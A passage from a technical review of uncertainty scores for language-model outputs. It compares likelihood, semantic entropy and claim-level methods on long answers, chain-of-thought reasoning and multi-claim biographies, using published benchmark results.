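| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| over 210 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

MSP clearly outperforms semantic entropy on outputs of up to six characters and matches it at 7 to 24. It falls behind by 0.06 at 25 to 85 characters and by 0.30 at 139 to 210. Perplexity does no better than MSP on the longer outputs, and much worse in two of the ranges. The paper recommends sampling scores for longer outputs.

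However, the tasks change along with the answer length. Reference answers average three to four tokens on MMLU, CoQA and TriviaQA, about 30 on summaries, 33 on translations and 129 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The top rows of the table are therefore mostly question answering, and the bottom rows are mostly other tasks.

Pooling tasks also inflates the PRR of some scores. The two models' translations had an average AlignScore of 0.81 to 0.85, while their summaries averaged 0.03 and 0.07. If a length range contains both, a score that rates every summary as more uncertain than every translation will get a high PRR, even if it doesn't separate good translations from bad ones. Something like this probably happened at 86 to 138 characters, where semantic entropy has a PRR of 0.72, compared with AlignScore PRRs between 0.10 and 0.30 on the summaries and translations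 separately. Likelihood does become weaker on the longer outputs, but the table probably exaggerates how much the sampling scores gain.

### Summaries and translations

The results for individual tasks avoid this problem. Each cell in the next table gives the PRR for Stable LM 2 12B and then for Mistral 7B. Each row also lists the quality measure, which matters a lot here. One of these measures, COMET, is a trained model that rates translations.

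| Task and quality measure | MSP | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | Degree matrix, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, AlignScore | −0.09 / 0.06 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | −0.24 / 0.06 | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.04 / 0.13 |
| French to English, COMET | 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.34 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.29 / 0.22 |
| French to English, AlignScore | 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.10 / 0.06 | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.21 / 0.22 |
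| German to English, COMET | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.41 / 0.34 |
| German to English, AlignScore | 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.08 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.29 |

Likelihood is close to useless on the summaries. On Stable LM, discarding the summaries with the lowest likelihood is worse than discarding summaries at random. Semantic entropy does better on both models, and so does predictive entropy, which ignores meaning. Grouping samples by meaning adds at most 0.03, so most of the gain comes from sampling. A possible reason is that a base model's greedy text can be very probable without being good, for example when it repeats a phrase or copies a sentence from the article. Ten random samples are less likely to do this.

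All of the summarisation results are based on poor summaries. Stable LM's average AlignScore was 0.03, so hardly any of its summaries agreed with their references, and PRR depends on how a score ranks the few good ones. Perplexity's PRR under ROUGE-L is 0.20 for one model and −0.19 for the other.

Translations are about as long as the summaries, yet likelihood does well on them. Under COMET, it beats the degree matrix in all four comparisons and semantic entropy in three of four, and trails semantic entropy by 0.01 in the other. The source text determines most of a translation's content, so fewer outputs are acceptable. Clumsy wording also lowers a translation's COMET score, whereas it doesn't matter in an answer to a factual question.

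AlignScore gives the opposite ranking on the same translations, with the degree matrix ahead of MSP by 0.12 to 0.20. As on short answers, a bias that AlignScore shares with the entailment model may explain part of this.

### Full-sentence answers

Aichberger and colleagues repeated their comparison with the same six models and three question sets, but asked for full sentences instead of short phrases. The Llama judge graded all the answers. The table gives the average AUROC.

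| Model | Likelihood | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy, frequency-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.649 | 0.545 | 0.600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruction-tuned | 0.615 | 0.599 | 0.609 |
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 0.649 | 0.558 | 0.571 |
| Llama 3.1 70B instruction-tuned | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.600 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B base | 0.612 | 0.574 | 0.624 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B instruction-tuned | 0.615 | 0.597 | 0.629 |

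Frequency-only semantic entropy was the best of the five sampling scores on every model. Likelihood beat it on three models, by 0.006 to 0.078, and lost to it on the other three, by 0.012 to 0.038. Only the wins on the two base Llama models were statistically significant. Likelihood beat plain semantic entropy on five of the six models.

All of the scores did much worse than on short phrases. Under the same judge, the average fell from 0.720 to 0.617 for likelihood, from 0.709 to 0.606 for frequency-only semantic entropy, and from 0.701 to 0.574 for plain semantic entropy. If wording harmed only likelihood, the sampling scores should have fallen less.

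Plain semantic entropy is also sensitive to wording, because it weights each group by the likelihoods of the sampled sentences. Suppose nine sampled sentences name Paris, each with a negative log-likelihood of 12 nats, and one names Lyon in a more common phrasing, with a negative log-likelihood of 7 nats. The Lyon sentence is then $e^5 \approx 148$ times as probable as each of the others. Summing the likelihoods in each group and rescaling gives Lyon 94% of the weight, although only one of the ten samples named it.

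Adding up the probabilities of sampled strings works for short answers because a few strings hold most of a meaning's probability and ten samples usually find them. A sentence can be worded in thousands of ways, so ten samples cover only a tiny share of each meaning's probability, and the size of that share is mostly luck. Counting samples avoids this problem because each meaning comes up in proportion to its total probability. This would explain why the frequency-only variant was the best sampling score on all six models for sentence-length answers but on only three for short answers under the same judge.

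Likelihood's strong results on the base Llama models are harder to explain. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so length may have helped, but that should apply to the other models as well. When Santilli and colleagues tested full sentences from instruction-tuned models, likelihood was nearly unrelated to the judge's labels. Asking for a sentence makes every score less reliable, but it doesn't consistently favour sampling.

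### Direct answers that ran long

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty scores on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, with and without reasoning before the answer. The next table gives AUROC on TriviaQA when the models answered directly.

| Model | MSP | Semantic entropy | Degree matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.676 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.847 | 0.753 | 0.757 |
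| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.618 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.597 | 0.814 | 0.836 |

Likelihood does slightly worse than semantic entropy on one Qwen3 model and much better on the other. On Llama 3.2, semantic entropy leads by 0.15 and 0.22, far more than in either direct comparison on short answers. The Llama results would be serious counterexamples to the short-answer result if the answers were short.

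The paper's calibration figures suggest that they weren't. Two of its measures are the calibration error, the average gap between the probability and the share of right answers, and the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If a score gives every answer a probability near zero, both measures roughly equal the model's accuracy. For MSP on Llama 3.2 1B, both are 0.290 and the model seems to have got about 30% of the questions right, so nearly all of its answers must have had a likelihood close to zero.

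That doesn't happen with a two-word answer from a model that is usually confident about each token. The calibration error of perplexity implies an average token probability of about 0.93 for this model, and at that probability it takes more than 60 tokens to bring the likelihood down to 1%. So the Llama models were apparently writing several dozen tokens per question. For Qwen3 1.7B, the same reasoning gives an average likelihood of about 0.7, which is normal for a short answer.

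So the Llama results look more like evidence about long outputs. All four models answered the same questions, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the table of PRR by length, although the models differ in more than output length. Short-answer questions don't guarantee short answers, so anyone who uses likelihood as an uncertainty score should check the length of what the model writes.

### Answer probability after a chain of reasoning

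Many systems have the model write out its reasoning before it gives the answer. The model has already committed to a conclusion by the time it writes the answer. The answer's likelihood may therefore not reflect the model's uncertainty as it would without the reasoning, even if the answer is short and has only one wording.

Suppose a model works through an arithmetic problem, and 60% of its possible lines of reasoning lead to 42 while the other 40% lead to 41. Once the model has written "so 6 × 7 gives the total", it is almost certain to write "42" next. Whichever way the reasoning goes, the answer tokens get a likelihood of perhaps 0.99, even though the probability that the model will answer 42 is about 0.60.

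Write $r$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the final answer. The probability of the answer is a sum over all the ways of reaching it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid r, x)$$

If the model is calibrated, this total is the chance that the answer is right, so the optimality argument for short answers applies to it. The likelihood of the answer tokens in a single reply is $P(a \mid r, x)$, which leaves out how likely the model was to produce the reasoning $r$. The likelihood of the whole reply is $P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid r, x)$, which is only one term of the sum. It is extremely small and depends mostly on how the reasoning is worded. For example, a 129-token solution with an average token probability of 0.9 has a likelihood of about one in a million.

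Sampling whole replies estimates the sum directly, because each sample follows its own line of reasoning and the share of samples that end in 42 estimates $P(42 \mid x)$. Suppose that on another question 95% of the lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. The answer tokens have a likelihood of 0.99 on both questions, so their likelihood can't show which answer is more reliable. With ten sampled replies to each question, the more reliable answer gets more agreement 96% of the time, and the two tie 3% of the time.

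Each sample has to start again from the question. If the model keeps its original reasoning and resamples only the final answer, it will write "42" nearly every time, and the ten samples will give the same misleading impression of certainty.

Replies are easy to group when the answer is a number or a letter, because the final answers can be extracted and checked for a match. This doesn't require an entailment model, and differences in how the replies word their reasoning don't matter.

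Greedy decoding can also reach a minority answer. If the single most probable reasoning path ends in 41, the model answers 41 even if 60% of sampled paths lead to 42. Only 40% of the samples would then agree with the model's answer, but its tokens would again have probabilities near 1.

### Worked solutions on GSM8K

GSM8K is the standard test for answers that follow a chain of reasoning. Vashurin and colleagues gave the base models five solved examples before each problem and graded only the final answer. Stable LM solved 55% of the problems and Mistral 38%.

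| Score | Stable LM 2 12B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Perplexity | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Degree matrix, word overlap | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Degree matrix, entailment | 0.27 | 0.34 |

MSP is 0.05 behind semantic entropy on Stable LM and 0.01 behind on Mistral, a much smaller gap than on the summaries, although the solutions are about four times as long. This may be because the solved examples give the solutions a fixed format, and because wrong steps can lower the probabilities of several tokens. Harder problems also tend to need longer solutions, and likelihood falls with length. Perplexity is 0.08 ahead of MSP on one model and 0.16 behind on the other, so its results don't settle how much length matters.

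On both models, the entailment version of the degree matrix had or tied for the best TriviaQA result among the sampling scores, but it is the worst of them in this table. Entailment models are poorly suited to comparing whole solutions, because two correct solutions can take different steps and fail to imply each other, while two that differ in a single digit can look almost identical. Word overlap works better here, perhaps because solutions that reach the same result share more of their numbers. Comparing whole solutions is therefore a weak test of the idea that samples should agree on the final answer.

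### Direct answers and reasoning compared

Ou and colleagues ran Qwen3 1.7B with and without a prompt that asks for a chain of reasoning. The table includes two more scores that use sampled replies. SelfCheckGPT measures how well the samples agree with the reply given, and BSDetector combines this kind of agreement with the model's judgement of its own answer. The numbers are AUROCs.

| Score | TriviaQA, direct | TriviaQA, reasoning | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, reasoning |
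|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.676 | 0.692 | 0.473 | 0.708 |
| Perplexity | 0.710 | 0.664 | 0.387 | 0.644 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.806 | 0.459 | 0.742 |
| Degree matrix | 0.699 | 0.844 | 0.457 | 0.884 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.650 | 0.820 | 0.438 | 0.907 |
| BSDetector | 0.723 | 0.655 | 0.347 | 0.927 |

On TriviaQA, the degree matrix beat likelihood by 0.023 for direct answers and by 0.152 when the model reasoned first. The questions and the model were the same, so the reasoning must account for most of the change. On GSM8K with reasoning, the degree matrix beat likelihood by 0.176 and SelfCheckGPT beat it by 0.199, with error margins below 0.02.

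The direct answers to GSM8K are weak evidence about any score. The model got only about 2% of them right, so AUROC depends on a handful of correct answers, and the margins are about 0.05. The other three open models also had single-digit accuracy, and likelihood and semantic entropy each led on some of them.

In the reasoning setting, MSP seems to be the likelihood of the whole reply. On GSM8K, its calibration error and Brier score were both about 0.69 while the model got about 70% of the problems right, which again suggests likelihoods close to zero. The experiment therefore shows that the probability of a whole chain is a poor substitute for the probability of its answer. It doesn't test how well the likelihood of the answer tokens alone would work.

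On GSM8K, semantic entropy gained much less from reasoning than the degree matrix (0.742 against 0.884). The likelihood weights, which the degree matrix does not use, are probably the cause here too. Their effect should be even stronger than on full sentences, because the likelihoods of long replies can differ by many orders of magnitude.

Ou and colleagues attribute the gains of the sampling scores to the richer information in the chains, such as intermediate steps on which the samples can agree or disagree. Their results give some reason to doubt this. Topo-UQ measures disagreement between steps directly, by turning several sampled explanations into graphs and comparing them. Its AUROC was 0.437 on TriviaQA and 0.458 on GSM8K, slightly worse than guessing. The four versions of CoT-UQ, another method designed for reasoning, scored between 0.48 and 0.57. Two lines of reasoning can differ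 in every step and both be right, so agreement on the conclusion may matter more than agreement on the steps.

The paper also reports that ranking improved over the direct setting by an average of 16% for the sampling scores and just under 10% for scores from a single reply. These averages include two measures that rise with the model's accuracy even if the scores rank no better, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 2% to 70%. The AUROCs in the table are easier to interpret, but they come from one small model. The average improvement in ranking was 24% for the Qwen3 models but only 4% for the Llama 3.2 models, so the advantage of sampling after reasoning may be smaller for other models.

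Reasoning didn't help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The AUROC for Qwen3 1.7B with reasoning was 0.572 for likelihood, 0.501 for semantic entropy and 0.603 for the degree matrix, with margins of error of nearly 0.05, so the differences are too small to rank the scores. Sampled answers are also harder to compare on HumanEval than on GSM8K, because two correct programs can look completely different.

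### What sampling costs when answers are long

Sampling takes the most compute on long outputs, where likelihood is weakest. Ten samples of a typical TriviaQA answer come to about 43 tokens, while ten GSM8K solutions of average length come to about 1,290. Both are about ten times the length of a single answer, but users will notice the extra compute more when a system already reasons at length.

Fewer samples may be enough when the alternative is to use the likelihood of the answer tokens. In the arithmetic example, three sampled replies all agree 28% of the time on the question where the paths split 60 to 40, and at least 86% of the time on the question where 95% of the paths lead to one answer. Three samples give a crude measure, but they separate two questions that look equally certain from the likelihood of their answer tokens.

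## Answers that make several claims

A model asked for a biography writes a paragraph with many claims, some of which may be false. A single score for the paragraph can't show which claims are wrong, so researchers split the text and score each claim separately. Likelihood does much worse on these claims than on short answers.

### One score for a whole text

Suppose a text makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A second text makes nine claims that are certainly true and one with a 60% chance, so it also has a 60% chance of being free of errors. The best possible score for whether a text contains an error would therefore be the same for both. But a reader can settle all the doubt about the second text by checking one claim, whereas the doubt about the first is spread evenly across all ten.

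Longer texts make the problem worse. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, asked five models for short biographies of 500 people. GPT-4o's biographies made about 24 claims each, and 79% of the graded claims were true. If errors were independent, only about one biography in 300 would be error-free. Almost every biography would then count as wrong, leaving hardly any right answers to compare with the wrong ones when calculating AUROC.

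An answer that makes several claims can be partly right, so Bouchard and colleagues graded each text by the share of its claims that were true, then measured the correlation between that share and each score. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

### Semantic entropy over whole texts

Semantic entropy groups two biographies together only if each contains everything in the other. Suppose a model has learned 20 facts about a person, has no uncertainty about any of them, and includes ten at random in each biography. The chance that two biographies include the same ten is 1 in 184,756. Ten samples will almost always form ten groups, so frequency-only semantic entropy takes its highest possible value, ln 10 or 2.30 nats. It takes the same value when the model generates a different made-up life story each time.

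Real entailment models are less strict, so the score keeps some information. The next table compares it with the average token probability of the whole text, which ranks texts the same way perplexity does. The numbers are Bouchard and colleagues' correlations between each measure and the share of true claims. The second set of texts consists of answers to 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

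| Model | Biographies: token probability | Biographies: semantic entropy | Science and geography: token probability | Science and geography: semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

On the two GPT models, the likelihood-based score did better than semantic entropy on both sets. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had no predictive value. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers by default, which can make the answer's tokens look certain, but the study didn't test whether that was the cause.

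Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't make semantic entropy reliable. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model asked to continue a biography may describe the person's family in one sample and their profession in the next. These samples differ in meaning only because the model is unsure which fact to mention, and it may be quite sure of both.

### Splitting a text into questions

Their solution turns the long text back into short answers. For the claim "Curie studied in Paris" from a biography of Marie Curie, a language model writes one or more questions that the claim could answer, such as "Where did Curie study?" The original model then answers each question three times. For each question, the method groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning, as usual, and computes the semantic entropy. The claim's score is the average over its questions.

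The question specifies which fact to give, so all the samples address the same one. It can also be answered briefly, with few possible wordings. Likelihood matches semantic entropy under these conditions, so it might also work at this stage.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other biographical coverage. They extracted 150 claims and labelled each by hand as true or false. GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities at the time, so they used the frequency-only version. With four answers per question, the entropy can take only five values (0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 and 1.39 nats), although averaging over several questions gives finer steps.

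The method had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also beat a version of P(True), a score based on the probability a model gives the word "True" when checking a statement. Token probabilities weren't available for a likelihood baseline, so the experiment can't show whether sampling was necessary once the claims had been turned into questions.

### The likelihood of one claim

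Likelihood can also score a claim without any new question. Vashurin and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the claim's own tokens and ignore the rest of the text. If $C$ is the set of token positions that belong to the claim,

$$P_C = \prod_{l \in C} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Finding $C$ requires a language model to list the claims in the text and match each to the tokens that express it. The experiments used GPT-4 for this, and it failed to match about 5% of the claims. The comparison excluded sampling scores because a sampled text may never mention the claim in question.

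The product leaves out the wording of other sentences, but it still depends on everything the model wrote earlier. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that gets a person's profession wrong and then makes up a life story to fit. If a biography has wrongly called someone a cellist, the tokens of a later sentence about an orchestra can have high probabilities, even though the model would never have made that claim without the earlier mistake.

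### Claim-conditioned probability

A claim's tokens also reflect choices unrelated to whether it is true. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), an earlier paper by Fadeeva and other researchers, distinguishes a model's uncertainty about what kind of claim to make next, which words to use for it, and which fact to state. Only uncertainty about the fact matters for checking the claim, and claim-conditioned probability is meant to isolate it.

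The method goes through the claim one token at a time and looks at the most probable alternatives to the token that the model wrote. An entailment model compares the claim so far with a version that has the alternative in place of the original token. The result decides what happens to the alternative's probability:

- If the meaning stays the same, the alternative counts in the claim's favour.
- If the two versions contradict each other, it counts against the claim.
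- If neither is true, the alternative would have begun a different claim, and the method drops it.

Let $E_l$ be the tokens at position $l$ that keep the meaning, including the one the model wrote, and $D_l$ the tokens that contradict it. The score for the token is

$$\text{CCP}_l = \frac{\sum_{t \in E_l} P(t \mid y_{<l}, x)}{\sum_{t \in E_l \cup D_l} P(t \mid y_{<l}, x)}$$

The method multiplies these scores over the claim's tokens, and one minus the product is the claim's uncertainty.

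Suppose a biography contains the true claim that Curie was born in Warsaw and the false claim that she studied in Berlin. The table uses invented probabilities.

| Token written | Probability | Alternatives | Treatment | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| born | 0.30 | "a" 0.50, "the" 0.20 | dropped | 1 |
| in | 0.60 | "on" 0.40 | dropped | 1 |
| Warsaw | 0.50 | "Warszawa" 0.30, "Paris" 0.20 | first counts for, second against | 0.80 |
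| studied | 0.90 | "worked" 0.10 | dropped | 1 |
| in | 0.90 | "with" 0.10 | dropped | 1 |
| Berlin | 0.40 | "Paris" 0.35, "Vienna" 0.25 | both count against | 0.40 |

The claim about Warsaw has a likelihood of 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.09, and the claim about Berlin has 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.32. Likelihood ranks the false claim above the true one because the model could have said many other things before it mentioned Curie's birthplace. Claim-conditioned probability ranks them correctly, with 0.80 for Warsaw and 0.40 for Berlin.

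The method needs only the next-token distributions and one run of the entailment model for each alternative, with no extra generations. But it conditions on the earlier text, so it can't detect a claim that follows naturally from an earlier mistake.

### Biographies in four languages

Vashurin and colleagues tested claim-level scores on biographies of 100 people, written in English, Arabic, Russian and Chinese. They chose the people by asking GPT-4 to list the most famous since 1900. The instruction-tuned models wrote up to 256 tokens about each person, and GPT-4 then extracted the claims and labelled each one as supported or unsupported. The table gives the share of unsupported claims and the AUROC of four scores. Here, P(True) comes from asking the model about each claim separately.

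| Model and language | Claims | Unsupported | Likelihood | Perplexity | Claim-conditioned probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 2,499 | 20.5% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Jais 13B, English | 1,100 | 16.7% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 1,031 | 17.4% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 3,104 | 58.6% | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
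| Yi 6B, Chinese | 2,703 | 20.0% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Claim-conditioned probability beat likelihood in every row, by 0.03 to 0.13. The smallest lead, for Jais in English, is no larger than the published error margins. On the Chinese biographies, likelihood did no better than guessing. Averaged over the rows, likelihood scored 0.60 and claim-conditioned probability 0.69. On short answers, likelihood usually scored between 0.7 and 0.8.

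The researchers checked GPT-4's labels against human ones and found 98% agreement in English and 89% in each of the other languages. But only 15.6% of the claims in the hand-checked Russian sample were false, compared with 58.6% in the full Russian set. A random sample of 275 claims couldn't differ that much if GPT-4 agreed with people on 89% of them. Either the sample came from different texts or some labels are wrong, so the Russian row deserves less weight.

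Claim-conditioned probability also did less well in Fan and colleagues' tests on larger models. On biographies, it averaged 0.651, against 0.620 for the perplexity of the claim's tokens. On texts about art, science and other topics, it averaged 0.533 against 0.552, and neither is much better than chance. Removing irrelevant wording therefore seems to help with some texts, but not reliably. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) proposes a newer way to score claims quickly.

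### Checking each claim against other samples

Sampling can score a claim directly if the model writes several texts and a checker asks whether each one supports the claim. Let $s$ be the claim, $y_1, \dots, y_m$ the sampled texts and $p_e(y_j, s)$ an entailment model's probability that $s$ follows from $y_j$. The claim's support is

$$\text{Support}(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, s)$$

If nine of ten newly sampled biographies state that Curie studied in Paris and none mentions Berlin, the Paris claim scores about 0.9 and the Berlin claim about 0. Unlike each claim's token probabilities, these samples aren't conditioned on the mistakes in the original text.

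Bouchard and colleagues compared this score with two other families of scores. Graph-based scores link every claim to the samples that support it and measure how central the claim is in that network. Scores in the other family turn each claim into a question, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and use one original answer and five sampled answers to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote one text to be judged and ten samples per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia, and the comparison excluded subjective claims.

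The next table gives the AUROC of the best score in each family, averaged over the five models. The researchers chose the best score for each model after seeing the results, so the values in all three rows are slightly inflated.

| Family | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Support from sampled texts | 0.768 | 0.687 |
| Graph-based | 0.773 | 0.685 |
| One question per claim | 0.635 | 0.572 |

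The simple support score was as good as the graph-based ones, which take about three times as many entailment comparisons. Five samples were nearly as good as ten.

Support can give a true but minor fact a low score, because the fact may appear in only one biography out of ten. A variant that penalises only contradictions avoids this problem, but it did worse than support in experiments. Facts that a model seldom mentions are apparently wrong more often, so a fact's absence from other samples is itself a sign of uncertainty.

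Scoring claims separately also lets a system remove the doubtful ones. When the researchers discarded the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. A single score for the whole text can't identify which claims to remove, even when it measures overall accuracy well.

The only token-probability score in the comparison is an average over the whole text, so there is no claim-level likelihood baseline. On biographies, the average support across claims correlated more strongly with the share of true claims than average token probability did (0.68 against 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, and 0.56 against 0.47 for GPT-4o). On science and geography, the two scores tied at 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, and token probability was slightly ahead for GPT-4o (0.27 against 0.23).

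### Why the questions did poorly

Turning claims into questions gave the worst results of the three families, although it was meant to restore the short-answer setting. Bouchard and colleagues attribute this to the size of the claims. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor," the natural question, "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", has several right answers, because she is also a comedian, writer and presenter. If the sampled answers name different professions, the score indicates doubt about a true claim. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this but puts the answer in the question.

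Larger units cause less trouble because a sentence that lists all of her professions can answer a question about all of them. On biographies, questions about whole sentences had an average AUROC of 0.670, compared with 0.635 for questions about single claims, even though errors are usually harder to detect in sentences. This may also be why Farquhar and colleagues got better results from questions, since their claims were larger, with only about seven per biography.

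Some claims also make sense only with the surrounding text. Bouchard and colleagues found 13 such claims in a hand check of 410.

### Whether likelihood recovers on short questions

Fan and colleagues come closest to testing likelihood on claims that have been turned into questions. They had six models each write five texts about each of 50 people from FActScore, a set of biography prompts, and each of 50 topics from LongFact, which covers many subjects. A model then wrote up to three questions per claim and answered them in a separate session, without seeing the original text. For GPT-4o alone, this produced 9,035 claims, 20,387 questions and 61,161 answers.

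Their own method, interrogative uncertainty quantification, combines the support from sampled texts with a check on whether the answers contradict the original text. A contradiction lowers confidence in that claim and, by decreasing amounts, in the claims after it. The printed formula can't be quite right, because it multiplies support by a weight that rises with contradictions, which would make a well-supported claim look more uncertain than a poorly supported one.

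The researchers also tested a score that uses only the answers' token probabilities. It computes the token entropy of each answer and averages it over the answers to a claim's questions. The table gives average AUROCs for the five open-weight models because the paper has no perplexity results for GPT-4o.

| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the claim's tokens | 0.620 | 0.552 |
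| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.651 | 0.533 |
| Token entropy of the short answers | 0.722 | 0.601 |
| Support from sampled texts | 0.853 | 0.726 |
| Interrogative uncertainty quantification | 0.887 | 0.742 |

Using token probabilities from short answers instead of the claim's own tokens raised AUROC by 0.102 on biographies and 0.049 on LongFact. It helped in nine of the ten combinations of model and data, but on biographies Llama 3.3 fell from 0.661 to 0.633. Token probabilities therefore recover part of their value once the question is short. Their AUROC is still more than 0.12 below that of support on both datasets, whereas on short-answer questions the gap between scores that need little computation and those that need more was usually a few hundredths.

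Token entropy has a flaw that likelihood wouldn't share. It measures how sure the model is of its new answers, whatever the original claim was. If the original claim is that Curie studied in Berlin, but the model answers "Paris" with near certainty every time it is asked where she studied, the entropy is close to zero and the claim looks safe. The likelihood of the claimed answer, "Berlin", given the same question would be very low.

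None of these studies measured that probability, and none compared likelihood with semantic entropy on the same questions. The nearest evidence comes from two of the studies, in which GPT-4o wrote biographies. Token entropy over its short answers scored 0.617 in Fan and colleagues' test, and semantic entropy over its short answers scored 0.60 in Bouchard and colleagues'. The support scores were also close, at 0.732 and 0.72, so the two tasks seem about equally hard. These results resemble the match on short answers, but they cover one model and two different set-ups, and both entropy scores are poor.

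The missing test would take little compute. For a text with 25 claims, the question-based method in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison needs 176 extra generations: one to extract the claims, 25 to write the questions and 150 to answer them. Computing the likelihood of each claimed answer would replace the 150 answers with 25 scoring passes. This wouldn't help with questions that have several right answers, which make both likelihood and semantic entropy unreliable.
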